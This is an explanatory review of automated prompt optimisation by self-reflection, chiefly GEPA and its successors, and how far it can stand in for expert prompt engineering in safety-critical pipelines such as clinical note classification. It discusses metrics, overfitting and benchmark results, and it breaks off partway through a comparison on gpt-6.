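# Automated prompt optimisation by self-reflection, and how far it can replace expert prompt engineering in safety-critical pipelines

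## Prompts, safety-critical pipelines and the expert's part in them

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. A prompt is the written instructions, with any worked examples, that the model receives along with each input. People have mostly written prompts by hand, through trial and error, and some do it professionally. In automated prompt optimisation, a program does this work instead. It runs a prompt on examples, has a language model critique the failures and propose a better prompt, and repeats the process. Whether such a program can replace a human expert is mainly a question of cost when the model writes product descriptions, but errors matter more when it sorts hospital notes or decides which requests a chatbot should refuse.

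### What a prompt does

Most applications reuse the same instructions for thousands of inputs. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of an instruction to classify a tweet as positive or negative, followed by a gap into which a program pastes each tweet. The survey calls the text with the gap a prompt template. In everyday use, "the prompt" usually means the fixed part of the template, which is the part an optimiser rewrites.

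Changing a prompt does not change the model. Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Decoding large language models for radiology* that fine-tuning, the main alternative, alters the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A hospital that rents a commercial model over the internet may have no access to the weights, but it can change its prompt in an afternoon.

An optimiser is a program that searches for a higher-scoring prompt. It starts with a seed prompt and runs it on the task model, which does the actual job. Each run on one example is a rollout. A judge, which may be a few lines of code or another language model, scores each output using a metric. A model called the reflector then reads the results and rewrites the prompt. The reflector may be the same model as the task model. GEPA, an optimiser from 2025, works this way.

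### Why small changes of wording matter

Prompts are worth optimising because some clear instructions work better than others. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked eleven models for answers of an exact length, varying only the phrasing of the requirement. The models complied 49.5% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words" and 28.9% of the time with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". Negative phrasing alone does not explain the gap, because "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the plain version, and in a nine-model comparison a wholly positive sentence lost 18 points when the number was put at the end.

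Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, used real hospital discharge summaries and three prompts that presented the same categories as prose, as a search for evidence, and as a questionnaire. With GPT-5.4, switching prompts changed the extracted main reason for admission on about one note in eight. With a smaller model from the same range, it did so on more than one in four. Switching between the two models under the same prompt changed it on nearly half. On the smaller model, the disagreements were concentrated in vague categories such as "other", while sharply defined ones such as pulmonary embolism were much more stable. Prompt wording seems to decide cases that the category definitions leave open. Murin had no human labels, so the figures measure how much the outputs changed, not which were right.

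Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mechanism. Write h for the model's internal representation of a prompt, and Δh for the difference between two prompts with the same meaning. To a first approximation, the difference in the log probability of the next token (a word or piece of a word) obeys

|Δ log p| ≤ ‖gradient of log p with respect to h‖ × ‖Δh‖.

In the models Liu and Chu examined, the distance between the internal representations of equivalent prompts, ‖Δh‖, grew from layer to layer instead of shrinking as one might expect. The bound on the difference between their outputs therefore stayed loose. A loose bound allows large differences but doesn't show that they occur. Better evidence that the internal differences affect the outputs is that forcing Δh to zero at a chosen layer made the outputs less sensitive to wording. None of the models had more than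 four billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

There may also be no single best wording. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found that a single template was rarely best or worst on every example, and that the interaction between template and example accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples. An optimiser therefore finds the wording that does best on average over the examples it is given.

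Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of models' reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid marking, which fails correct answers that arrive in an unexpected form. Across twelve templates on a set of science questions, the accuracy of one model, Gemma-2, had a standard deviation of 0.28 under the usual automatic scoring and 0.005 when a language model judged whether the answers were correct. This is a large correction to the older literature, but it does not apply to the word-count results, where the task is entirely about the form of the answer, or to Murin's, where the model chose from a fixed list. In a working system, the next program in the pipeline is often as rigid as the scoring script, and will also fail on a correct answer in the wrong format.

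### Two kinds of error, two kinds of expert

A pipeline is a chain of steps in which each step works on the output of the one before. For example, a model reads a note and either flags it or leaves it, and a nurse then decides whether to call the patient. A pipeline is safety-critical if a mistake in it can hurt somebody. A system that flags things can miss a true case (a false negative) or flag something harmless (a false positive), and these mistakes are seldom equally serious.

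Whether missed cases or false alarms do more harm depends on the task. Saha and Edgcomb (2026) work through two examples in *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, a tutorial for clinical teams. In children's emergency notes that might mention suicidal thoughts or self-injury, they prioritised finding every case, because a miss could delay help. In notes on adults who might have stopped taking antipsychotic medication, they gave more weight to avoiding false alarms, which waste clinicians' attention.

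Skill with wording is not enough to make that decision. A prompt engineer knows how to phrase instructions so that a model follows them, but may know little about the subject. A domain expert, such as a neurologist, can tell whether an output is correct. One person can be both, and Vahdati and colleagues would ideally have radiologists revise radiology prompts themselves. Software developers quoted in *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026) similarly said that a well-structured prompt can still fail if it leaves out the project's constraints or the organisation's conventions.

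*Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested how well models picked out relevant papers for medical reviews. Performance improved most when the prompt included the review's inclusion and exclusion criteria, which only someone who understood the review could have supplied. Adding them raised F1, a score that combines misses and false alarms, by about 8 percentage points. Telling the model in general terms that it was screening papers for a review added less than one point, and the length of the prompt made no detectable difference.

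### Where human judgement enters

Any prompt project, with or without an optimiser, contains eight places where somebody has to exercise judgement:

1. defining the task, including what counts as a case;
2. labelling examples with the right answer;
3. choosing the metric;
4. writing the seed prompt;
5. explaining errors;
6. reviewing the finished prompt and its outputs;
7. deciding whether to release it;
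8. watching it in use.

An optimiser most clearly takes over revising the seed prompt and explaining errors. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) argues that expertise is then needed earlier in the process, because the software still depends on an expert's criteria and way of breaking up the task. That is hard to dispute for the first three items on the list, but more open to question for the fifth.

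Errors are hard to explain correctly. Saha and Edgcomb's early prompts mishandled denials ("denies suicidal ideation") and symptoms from years ago, and adding explicit rules about both improved the results. They also warn that an apparent error may come from a wrong label or from a note that anyone would find ambiguous. A reflector that treats every label as correct will change the prompt to fit the wrong ones. A model's account of its own error is also an unreliable record of what happened inside it. Schulhoff and colleagues describe such an account as possible reasoning steps that could be true but may not be accurate.

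Sometimes a model also does the labelling, and its labels can then depend on how the prompt is worded. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a model to label work tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation. When the researchers reworded the labelling prompt three times without changing its rules, the new labels matched the old ones on 84% to 89% of 1,000 tasks.

The same goes for a metric that relies on a language model as judge, because the judge has its own prompt. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave judges five versions of the same scoring instructions, which human raters had found highly equivalent. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Repeating one wording gave 0.89. Changing the wording lowered this to about 0.40 on average, while human annotators working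 from the reworded instructions reached 0.80. Agreement between judgements was higher on a concrete question, such as whether an answer follows from the evidence supplied (0.69), than on overall quality (0.28). Hua and colleagues found their judges steady, but they varied the task model's prompt, not the judge's instructions. So whoever words the judge's instructions partly decides what counts as success in the optimisation.

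One reason to monitor a prompt in use is that a provider can change the model behind an unchanged interface, and the same prompt then gives different results. Schulhoff and colleagues call this prompt drift. Murin's comparison of two models suggests how large the effect could be, although a routine update presumably changes less than a switch to a model of a different size.

### Keeping the examples apart

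A prompt can improve on the examples used to develop it without improving on new ones. This is overfitting, and the usual precaution is to split the examples into three sets. The optimiser or engineer writes prompts using the training set, chooses among them using the validation set, and measures the chosen prompt on the test set. Many authors call the first two sets together the "development set".

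A test set becomes a second validation set once someone adjusts the prompt in response to the test score. Murin set aside 150 notes and used them only once. Saha and Edgcomb developed their prompts on 100 synthetic notes, then tested them unchanged on 200 others written by a different language model, so that the prompts could not gain an advantage by fitting one generator's style. Keeping test results out of prompt development is more important with an optimiser, because a search through hundreds of prompts will find a few that score well by luck.

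### Counting errors

Four counts describe the performance of any prompt that flags items: true positives (TP, cases flagged), false negatives (FN, cases missed), false positives (FP, non-cases flagged) and true negatives (TN, non-cases left alone). The standard measures follow from them:

- Prevalence = (TP + FN) / all items
- Sensitivity, or recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)
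- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Take an invented set of 100 notes, 20 of which describe a patient in danger, and two prompts.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged (TP) | 18 | 12 |
| Cases missed (FN) | 2 | 8 |
| Non-cases flagged (FP) | 16 | 4 |
| Non-cases left alone (TN) | 64 | 76 |
| Prevalence | 0.20 | 0.20 |
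| Sensitivity | 18/20 = 0.90 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| Specificity | 64/80 = 0.80 | 76/80 = 0.95 |
| Precision | 18/34 = 0.53 | 12/16 = 0.75 |
| F1 | 36/54 = 0.67 | 24/36 = 0.67 |

Prompts A and B have the same F1 score, but B misses four times as many patients in danger. An optimiser using F1 as its metric would rate them equally. Accuracy, the share of all notes classified correctly, is higher for B (88%) than for A (82%), and a prompt that flagged nobody would score 80%.

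If one miss does as much harm as k false alarms, prompt A's total harm is 2k + 16 and prompt B's is 8k + 4, so A is better whenever k is above 2. For suicide risk, most people would put k far higher. One remedy is the F2 score, 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP), which counts a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm and gives A 0.79 and B 0.63. But somebody has to choose that weight of four, which is also a judgement about harm.

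A different problem is that precision depends on prevalence. Half of Saha and Edgcomb's development notes for the self-injury task were positive by design, and their prompt found all 50 positive notes with 5 false alarms, a precision of 0.91. In a clinic where 2% of notes were positive, the same prompt with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 20 notes correctly and 98 incorrectly in every 1,000, and its precision would fall to 0.17.

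Test sets in medicine are often small, too. With 20 true cases, one patient moves sensitivity by five percentage points, about the size of the gains people report. In *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms*, a refined prompt raised average sensitivity on 236 Dutch emergency reports from 0.810 to 0.859, each with a margin of nearly 0.06 either way. The "minimal" prompt in that comparison already contained the rules physicians had followed when labelling by hand, so it included a good deal of expert knowledge before refinement began.

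### Revising an answer and revising a prompt

People use "self-reflection" for two procedures. In one, a model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it. The revision affects only that answer and doesn't carry over to the next patient's note. In the other, a model reviews results from many inputs and rewrites the prompt, which then affects every future answer until somebody changes it again.

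Murin's study includes a small example of the second procedure. One of the three prompts kept disagreeing with the other two, so a program sent it to GPT-5.4 with samples of the disagreements and asked for a revision. The program accepted a revision only if it left the output's fields and permitted values unchanged. Two rounds cut the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75. However, the metric was agreement with the other two prompts, and all three could agree and still be wrong. Murin then chose one of the prompts that the loop had not revised and ran it on all 331,793 admissions.

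A bad sentence in a prompt repeats its error wherever it applies, whereas a bad revision of one answer harms at most one patient. But the prompt is fixed before anyone relies on it, so a domain expert can read it, test it on labelled cases and reject it. An expert has no such chance to review the changes when a model revises its answers as it runs, and the model usually has no correct answer to check itself against.

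## How a model critiques and rewrites a prompt

The first optimisers built on language models relied on scores and did not ask the model to explain errors. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) sketches how that changed. APE (2023) gives a model worked examples and asks which instruction they seem to follow, then scores the guesses and keeps the best. OPRO (2024) gives the model earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. The scores show which wordings did well, but the model has to guess why.

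In ProTeGi (2023), a model reads examples that the prompt got wrong, writes a criticism of the prompt that gives a reason for the errors, and edits the prompt accordingly. The criticism is called a "textual gradient", after the gradient in neural network training, which gives the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the error. The analogy is loose, because a gradient is calculated from the error, while a written criticism may be wrong. TextGrad (2024) extends the idea to systems with several components, passing criticism back from each component to the one before it.

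DSPy (2024) is a framework for programs that make several model calls, each with its own prompt. It fills those prompts with worked examples taken from the program's own successful runs. MIPROv2, an optimiser within DSPy, chooses instructions and worked examples together. In the comparison reported in *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), MIPROv2 drafted 18 instructions and 18 sets of worked examples. A statistical model, updated after each trial, then predicted which combination would score highest. Because MIPROv2 drafts its instructions before this search begins, a failure during the search can change which instruction is chosen but can't improve the wording of any of them.

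GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) keeps a pool of prompts and, throughout the search, rewrites one at a time using written feedback on failures. It uses an evolutionary rule to select the next prompt to rewrite.

### One round of GEPA

GEPA takes a program with a seed prompt, a set of examples with their right answers, a metric, and a limit on the number of rollouts. It looks for the prompt with the highest average score it can find within that limit. A round goes as follows:

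1. GEPA picks a parent prompt from the pool. If the program contains several prompts, it works on them in turn.
2. It runs the program on three training examples and saves the traces, which record the inputs, the reasoning, any use of tools and the outputs.
3. A feedback function scores each output and adds a written comment.
4. The reflector reads the parent prompt, the traces and the comments, and writes a new version, the child.
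5. GEPA runs the child on the same three examples and discards it unless it scores higher than the parent.
6. A child that passes goes through the whole validation set and joins the pool, with its score on every example.

When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

One of the tasks was HotpotQA, a set of questions that each take more than one Wikipedia article to answer. The program searches with the original question, summarises what it finds and writes a second search query. The seed prompt for this last step told the model only to produce a query from the question and the summary. The feedback function listed the articles that the program still had to find. The reflector inferred from such lists that repeating the original question was of little use. The rewritten prompt tells the model to search for something the summary suggests but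 does not cover. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

The list of missing articles gave the reflector much more information than a bare score of zero would have. It is close to an answer key, and somebody had to supply it. On a clinical task, an equally useful comment might identify the sentence that makes a note a true case. Producing that comment would take a domain expert, or labels detailed enough for a program to generate it.

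Besides improving the wording, the reflector has standing instructions to find niche, domain-specific facts in the examples and copy them into the new prompt, because the task model may not have them later. It should also include any strategy that worked and seems likely to work again. GEPA therefore moves subject knowledge from the labelled examples into the prompt, which a domain expert and a prompt engineer would normally do together.

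Three examples are a weak test of whether a child prompt is better than its parent. If each prompt has an independent 50% chance of answering any question correctly, the child will still beat the parent on three questions about a third of the time. The validation set is meant to catch these chance wins, but it takes many rollouts because it has 300 examples in three of the four original tasks. On HotpotQA, GEPA reached its best result after 6,438 rollouts, only 737 of them on training examples.

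Zhou and Cheng (2026) point out in *Explore More, Validate Less* that a round can also produce nothing. If the parent prompt gets all three examples right, GEPA has used model calls but has no error to learn from. This happens more often as prompts improve. With a prompt that is 95% accurate, 86% of random batches of three contain no error. Rare errors are also hard to find this way, since a type of failure that affects one example in a hundred appears in only about 3% of batches. Safety-critical tasks often combine high accuracy with rare, serious errors, so whoever assembles the training set may need to add extra examples of those errors.

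### Which prompts become parents

The obvious way to choose a parent is to take the prompt with the best average. Agrawal and colleagues found that this tends to bring one quick improvement, after which the search spends the rest of its budget failing to improve the same prompt. GEPA looks at individual examples instead. Suppose the pool holds three prompts with these scores on a validation set of three examples:

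| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Prompt B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Prompt C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Best score | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

GEPA first lists the prompts that reach the best score on each example. These are A and C on example 1, A alone on example 2, and B alone on example 3. It then removes every prompt that another one dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on every example and better on at least one. A matches C on examples 1 and 3 and beats it on example 2, so GEPA removes C. Nothing dominates B, because no other prompt solves example 3. The remaining prompts, A and B, form the Pareto frontier.

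GEPA picks the next parent from the surviving prompts, with a probability proportional to the number of examples on which each prompt is among the best. A is among the best on two examples and B on one, so GEPA picks A two times in three and B one time in three. B and C have the same average, but B contains something new, while rewriting C is unlikely to produce anything that A does not already contain.

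With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this rule gave an average test score of 61.3 over four tasks, compared with 54.9 when GEPA always rewrote the best prompt so far. That is a large difference, given that the only change was how GEPA chose which prompt to rewrite.

However, GEPA uses the frontier only to choose which prompts to rewrite. If the search stopped at this point, GEPA would return A, which has the best average score. If example 3 were the only note in the set about a patient in danger, GEPA would return a prompt that misses it, even though it had kept B, the only prompt that catches it, for rewriting.

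GEPA has an optional step, called merging, for programs with several prompts. If two candidates descend from the same ancestor, and one has improved the first prompt while the other has improved the second, GEPA can build a child with both improvements. Neither candidate may be an ancestor of the other or score below the common ancestor. Merging raised the average score for GPT-4.1 mini, a small commercial model, from 67.0 to 68.7, but lowered it for Qwen3-8B from 61.3 to 57.6. Agrawal and colleagues used the same settings for both models and suspect that they merged at the wrong time for Qwen3-8B.

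### An evolved privacy prompt

In PUPA, another of the tasks, a trusted model rewrites a user's request so that a more powerful outside model can help without learning who the user is. The metric combines the quality of the final answer with the amount of personal information that leaks. The seed prompt, a two-sentence description of what the rewritten request is for, scored 82.3. The next version on the path to the best prompt scored 91.0, and later ones passed 94.

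The best version of the prompt is several hundred words long. It tells the model to replace every name of a person or company with a role, such as "a client", and not just blur part of the name. The model must also turn places into broad regions, exact dates into phrases like "recently", and internal system names and product codes into neutral descriptions. It should work out whether the user wants a translation, a summary or an email and preserve that purpose, and it must add a paragraph explaining what it removed and why.

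Most of this is what a careful privacy officer might write, and it came from scores and examples. But a privacy officer would probably question two passages in the prompt, even though it got the highest score in the search. One illustrates the rules with a person's full name and a place name, apparently copied from the training queries. If the training examples were hospital notes, copying from them in the same way could put a patient's details into a prompt that is sent with every request. The other passage tells the model to handle requests for biographies by removing the person's real name and asking for a generic four-paragraph summary about "a notable individual", which leaves the outside model with no way to write about the right person.

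### What GEPA outperformed

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with the program's seed prompts, with MIPROv2, and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO runs the model several times on the same example and adjusts its weights towards the runs that scored better than the rest of the group. Apart from HotpotQA and PUPA, the tasks were IFBench, which tests whether answers meet exact requirements such as mentioning a word three times, and HoVer, in which a program has to find all the articles needed to check a claim. The test scores, out of 100, were:

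| | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, seed prompts | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 43.3 | 35.9 | 38.7 | 86.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, MIPROv2 | 55.3 | 36.2 | 47.3 | 81.6 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, GEPA | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, seed prompts | 38.0 | 47.8 | 46.3 | 78.6 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, MIPROv2 | 58.0 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 83.4 | 59.7 |
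| GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA | 69.0 | 52.7 | 51.7 | 94.5 | 67.0 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each task. GEPA reached its best results after 678 rollouts on IFBench, 2,157 on PUPA and between 6,400 and 6,900 on the other two. The advertised "35 times fewer" is the IFBench figure. MIPROv2 had about the same budget as GEPA, so GEPA's lead comes from a better search. The gains were smallest on IFBench, where the test set contained kinds of requirement that never appeared in training. With merging, Qwen3-8B scored 28.2 there, well below its score with the seed prompts.

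The first version of the paper reported that GEPA led GRPO by an average of 10 points across the four tasks above. In the version published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026) reported an average lead of 6 points across six tasks, with a largest lead of 19. These averages imply that GRPO did slightly better than GEPA on the two added sets of mathematics problems, AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math, taken together, and it beat GEPA outright on AIME-2025. The abstract also puts GEPA "over 10 percentage points" ahead of MIPROv2, which holds for individual tasks, but the average lead in the table is 6.2 points with Qwen3-8B and 7.3 with GPT-4.1 mini.

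No prompt engineer took part in the comparison. The seed prompts were a line or two each, and the one for HotpotQA hardly describes the task. The experiments show that GEPA can turn such a minimal prompt into a good one using a few hundred labelled examples, but not how much it would improve a prompt that a skilled person had already spent a week on.

### What the reflector should read

GEPA shows the reflector a random batch of examples. Zhou and Cheng tested whether selecting them differently works better, comparing nine strategies in a search modelled on GEPA. Qwen3.5-9B, another small open model, served as both task model and reflector. In each of 20 rounds, the task model answered 20 training examples using a parent prompt, and the reflector wrote up to five child prompts, each normally based on a group of three of those answers. Under most strategies, a child had to beat its parent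 on its own group before going on to validation. The gains below are in percentage points over the seed prompt on the test set, averaged over three runs of each final prompt. GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, has its own column.

| Strategy | What the reflector reads | Average gain, five datasets | Gain on GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures only | wrong answers | +8.0 | −3.1 |
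| Balanced mix | wrong and right answers, 2:1 or 1:2 | +7.5 | −2.7 |
| Alternating | random answers, on every second call | +5.2 | −2.7 |
| With knowledge | random answers, with orders to copy facts | +4.6 | −0.9 |
| No examples, tested | the task description only | +4.5 | −2.0 |
| No knowledge | random answers, with a ban on copying facts | +3.7 | −0.7 |
| Natural mix | random answers | +3.6 | −0.4 |
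| Model as judge | random answers; a model picks the child | +2.2 | +1.1 |
| No examples, untested | the task description only | +1.4 | −3.6 |

Showing only failures gave the largest average gain, but nearly all of it came from LiveBench-Math, where the score rose from 34.0 to 67.7. On the other four datasets, the average gain was about 1.5 points, and the balanced mix did slightly better.

Even the LiveBench-Math gain may have little to do with mathematics. The winning prompt is mostly about the form of the answer, although Zhou and Cheng cautiously suggest that learning from failures improved the model's reasoning procedures. The prompt tells the model to put the result in a box, to keep the reasoning short enough to finish within the length limit, and to write a single letter for multiple-choice questions, even when the question explicitly asks for the letter five times. The scoring script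 evidently rejected "EEEEE" where the right answer was "E". A reflector that reads failures will quickly discover which answers the script accepts, which is useful but becomes risky if the script's scoring is wrong.

On GPQA, eight of the nine strategies scored below the seed prompt on the test set. The exception, the model acting as judge, never replaced the seed prompt, so its gain of 1.1 points is just variation between runs. The failures-only prompt gained 4.7 points on the validation set but lost 3.1 on the test set. Across all nine strategies, the average was a gain of 4.9 points in validation and a loss of 1.7 in testing. Losses of this size on 150 questions could be chance, but the validation gains did not carry over. A reflector that knows no more science than the task model can do little to improve its answers to questions it can't answer, and the search may then just be selecting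 prompts that scored well by chance.

Two results in the table cast some doubt on the importance of reflection. A reflector that saw only the task description, and no examples, gained 4.5 points on average when the search tested its children before validation, more than the 3.6 points gained from reading random answers. Without the early test, the same reflector gained only 1.4. Letting a model choose among the children, with a measured check only on its choice, gained 2.2. In these experiments, testing candidates against labelled examples seems to have mattered at least as much as reading the errors. People still provide the labels and the metric in most safety-critical tasks, so experts may contribute more to an "automatic" result than the description of the algorithm suggests.

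The study is limited because it used one small model, ran each search once per dataset, and gave the strategies equal numbers of rounds but not equal numbers of model calls. A stronger reflector might make better use of what it reads.

### Right answers that a new prompt breaks

An average score can hide many changes in individual answers, so Zhou and Cheng compared the answers under the old and new prompts example by example. They calculated the share of previously right answers that the new prompt got wrong and the share of previously wrong answers that it got right.

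On GPQA, the failures-only prompt broke 19.6% of the right answers and repaired 26.4% of the wrong ones. The second percentage is larger, but the seed prompt had more right answers to lose. The rates correspond to 19 broken out of 97 and 14 repaired out of 53, so

change in accuracy = (repaired − broken) / all examples = (14 − 19) / 150 = −3.3 points.

That is for one run; the average over three runs was −3.1. A more extreme case comes from IFBench, with the reflector that saw no examples and whose children had no early test. The average score barely moved, from 30.0 to 29.5, but the new prompt broke 11 of the 26 answers that had been fully correct and repaired 11 of the other 74. Nearly a quarter of the answers switched between right and wrong, which the average alone doesn't show.

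In a safety-critical pipeline, a new prompt could remove ten false alarms, miss three real cases that the old prompt caught, and still improve accuracy. Staff may also have learned to check by hand the kinds of cases the old prompt got wrong, but they have no reason to check the kinds it got right.

GEPA's own rules offer little protection against new errors. A child prompt passes the first test if its total score on the batch is higher than its parent's, so it can fail a case the parent got right as long as it corrects two others. GEPA then chooses the final prompt by average score. A metric that penalises misses heavily would help, as would a fixed list of critical cases that every new prompt must still get right before release. Someone who understands the harm that errors could cause would have to draw up that list.

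Some of the breakage is noise, since a model that samples its answers will change some of them even under an identical prompt, and Zhou and Cheng counted only a single run. On GPQA, for example, the natural-mix prompt broke 10 answers and repaired 18 in that run, an apparent gain of more than 5 points, but its average over three runs was slightly below the seed prompt's. Anyone using this count to approve a prompt should first run the old prompt twice to see how many answers change with no change in prompt.

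### Later optimisers

Several methods from 2026 try to fix weaknesses of GEPA. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, argue that GEPA keeps adding rules and caveats, which makes prompts longer but not more accurate. ESPO has the reflector read all the training errors at once and sort them into three to seven patterns. It then generates candidates in four ways: fixing the causes of the errors, merging redundant rules, softening rules that are triggered too often, and adding facts. It resamples the validation set 20 times with replacement and chooses the candidate that scores highest most often. This favours prompts whose lead does not depend on a few examples.

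Across seven datasets, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the task model, ESPO averaged 74.7% and GEPA 70.9%, and ESPO's prompts were 47% shorter. Shortening GEPA's prompts with a length limit barely changed their accuracy, so brevity alone does not explain ESPO's lead. On a task of sorting tweets by sentiment, ESPO's more careful selection by itself raised GEPA's score by 3.6 points. Adding only ESPO's four ways of writing candidates lowered it by 1.2 points; with more candidates, it is more likely that one scores highest by chance.

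All these searches began from deliberately bad prompts. The one for PUPA told the model to refuse to answer. Liu and colleagues explain that when earlier benchmarks started from prompts that people had carefully written, the optimisers finished within one or two points of each other, leaving little to compare. Starting from bad prompts is therefore sensible when comparing optimisers, but the earlier results also suggest that much of an optimiser's advantage disappears once a competent person has written the first draft.

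Reflective Prompt Tuning (RPT) imitates the way a human prompt engineer works. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues, 2026), the reflector can call a diagnostic program that runs the prompt on the whole training set, has a model explain each failure and groups the explanations into recurring problems. The reflector also keeps its earlier reports, so it can detect when a problem remains after two attempts to fix it. With GPT-5 as the reflector, RPT gained an average of 12 points over its starting prompts on three reasoning tasks, and GEPA gained 8. With three other reflectors, two of them much smaller models, GEPA gained more than RPT, though from lower starting scores. Long diagnostic reports seem to help only when the reflector is capable enough to use them.

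RPT can also use the task model's stated confidence, rewarding prompts that produce high confidence in correct answers and low confidence in wrong ones. That could be valuable in a pipeline that sends low-confidence cases to a human reviewer, because a wrong answer stated with high confidence would never reach the reviewer.

In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng aim to cut the cost of validation. Their method builds a pool of 100 prompts using only the quick three-example test, then runs 20 of them on the full validation set. The better of its two ways of picking those 20 beat the initial prompt in all ten combinations of model and dataset, while GEPA, with 30 full validations, did so in five. Running fewer full validations saves money, but the validation set is where a bad prompt is most likely to be caught before anyone uses it. For a task with rare and serious errors, that money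 might be better spent on a larger validation set with more examples of those errors.

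## Optimised against hand-written prompts on recent models

Most of GEPA's published gains come from small models and from seed prompts of a line or two. A team with a running product usually has a stronger model and a prompt that someone has spent time on, so it needs to know how much an optimiser would add. Three studies from 2026 include a hand-written prompt in their comparisons. On recent models, the results range from no difference to a clear advantage for GEPA, but on one older model the hand-written prompt did much better.

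### No gain on qwen3.8-flash

*Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) ran its main comparison on qwen3.8-flash, a recent model that reasons before it answers. The tasks were financial analysis, extracting information from contracts, and mathematics. Each task had 5 examples for developing prompts, 8 for choosing among them and 20 for testing the result.

Yang and Li compared four kinds of optimiser with two controls, a hand-written prompt and a basic unoptimised prompt, which they call zero-shot. Genome search divides a prompt into parts, such as the role, constraints, worked examples and output format, and tries alternatives for each. Profile-guided mutation does the same but uses a profile of the model's strengths and weaknesses to decide which parts to change. The other two were GEPA and ESPO.

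Genome search ran from two starting points. One was the basic prompt. The other was a version that rules based on the model's profile had already altered, for example by adding worked examples. The average test scores, out of 1, were:

| | Financial analysis | Contracts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.667 | 0.977 | 0.844 |
| Hand-written prompt | 0.669 | 0.978 | 0.844 |
| Search from the basic prompt | 0.666 | 0.977 | 0.844 |
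| Search from the altered prompt | 0.309 | 0.704 | 0.777 |

Running the same prompt twice on the same day could move the score by 0.007, so the scores in the first three rows are indistinguishable. GEPA's gain of 0.002 on financial analysis was within this variation, as was ESPO's result. Neither manual nor automated optimisation measurably improved on the basic prompt.

On financial analysis, the search from the altered prompt scored well below the basic prompt. Of the six scores Yang and Li list, three are between 0.13 and 0.15, close to the lowest the judge gives, and three are around 0.57. The rules had made the prompt worse before the search began, and the search budget was too small to undo the harm. On contracts, two runs scored 0.98 and 0.96 and a third scored 0.17, so a team that ran the search only once would probably have seen one of the good results.

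The noise figure measures variation between repeat runs on the same 20 examples, not how closely those examples resemble others. On contracts, the score could rise by only two points. The results are good evidence that these searches hardly changed the model's performance, but weaker evidence that no better prompt exists. On financial analysis, GEPA later found a much better prompt for a different model.

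### Three kinds of room for improvement

Yang and Li use "headroom" for the gap between a system's current score and the best score it could reach. They distinguish three kinds, in which the model lacks the knowledge to answer, runs out of space before it finishes, or misunderstands the required answer format. They argue that a new prompt helps only with the third.

Limiting answers to 150 tokens, to test the effect of cut-off output, lowered the score to 0.15, and none of the optimisation methods raised it. The test of missing knowledge used problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, chosen so that the model got about one in ten right with the basic prompt. With each of the six prompts compared, the model answered 2 or 3 of 30 test problems correctly. GEPA's reflector collected rules about chemical notation and the limits of certain approximations in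 physics, but they did not help on new problems. Thirty problems are too few to reveal a modest gain, though a second round with 100 also found no significant difference between GEPA and the basic prompt.

On 190 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science set, the basic prompt already scored about 0.87. GEPA ran for 28 rounds and accepted no revisions. Zhou and Cheng's much smaller model had also gained nothing on GPQA, so the lack of improvement seems to be due to the task and not just to the strength of the model.

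Format problems are different because the model can already produce the right answer, and the prompt only has to specify the format that the judge or the next program in the pipeline accepts. They are also the easiest kind of problem for a person to fix, if they notice it.

### GEPA's gain on gpt-6

The strongest task model in any of these studies is gpt-6, which Yang and Li tested on financial analysis. Their abstract reports a gain of 0.14 for GEPA, while the main text gives GEPA's prompt a score of 0.891 against 0.704 for the basic prompt, a difference of 0.19. The smaller figure comes from a later analysis in which they scored the prompt again:

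| Prompt on gpt-6 | Score | Gain over basic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.704 | |
| GEPA's prompt, first reported score | 0.891 | 0.188 |
| GEPA's prompt, scored again | 0.844 | 0.140 |
| The same, without its style rules | 0.809 | 0.105 |

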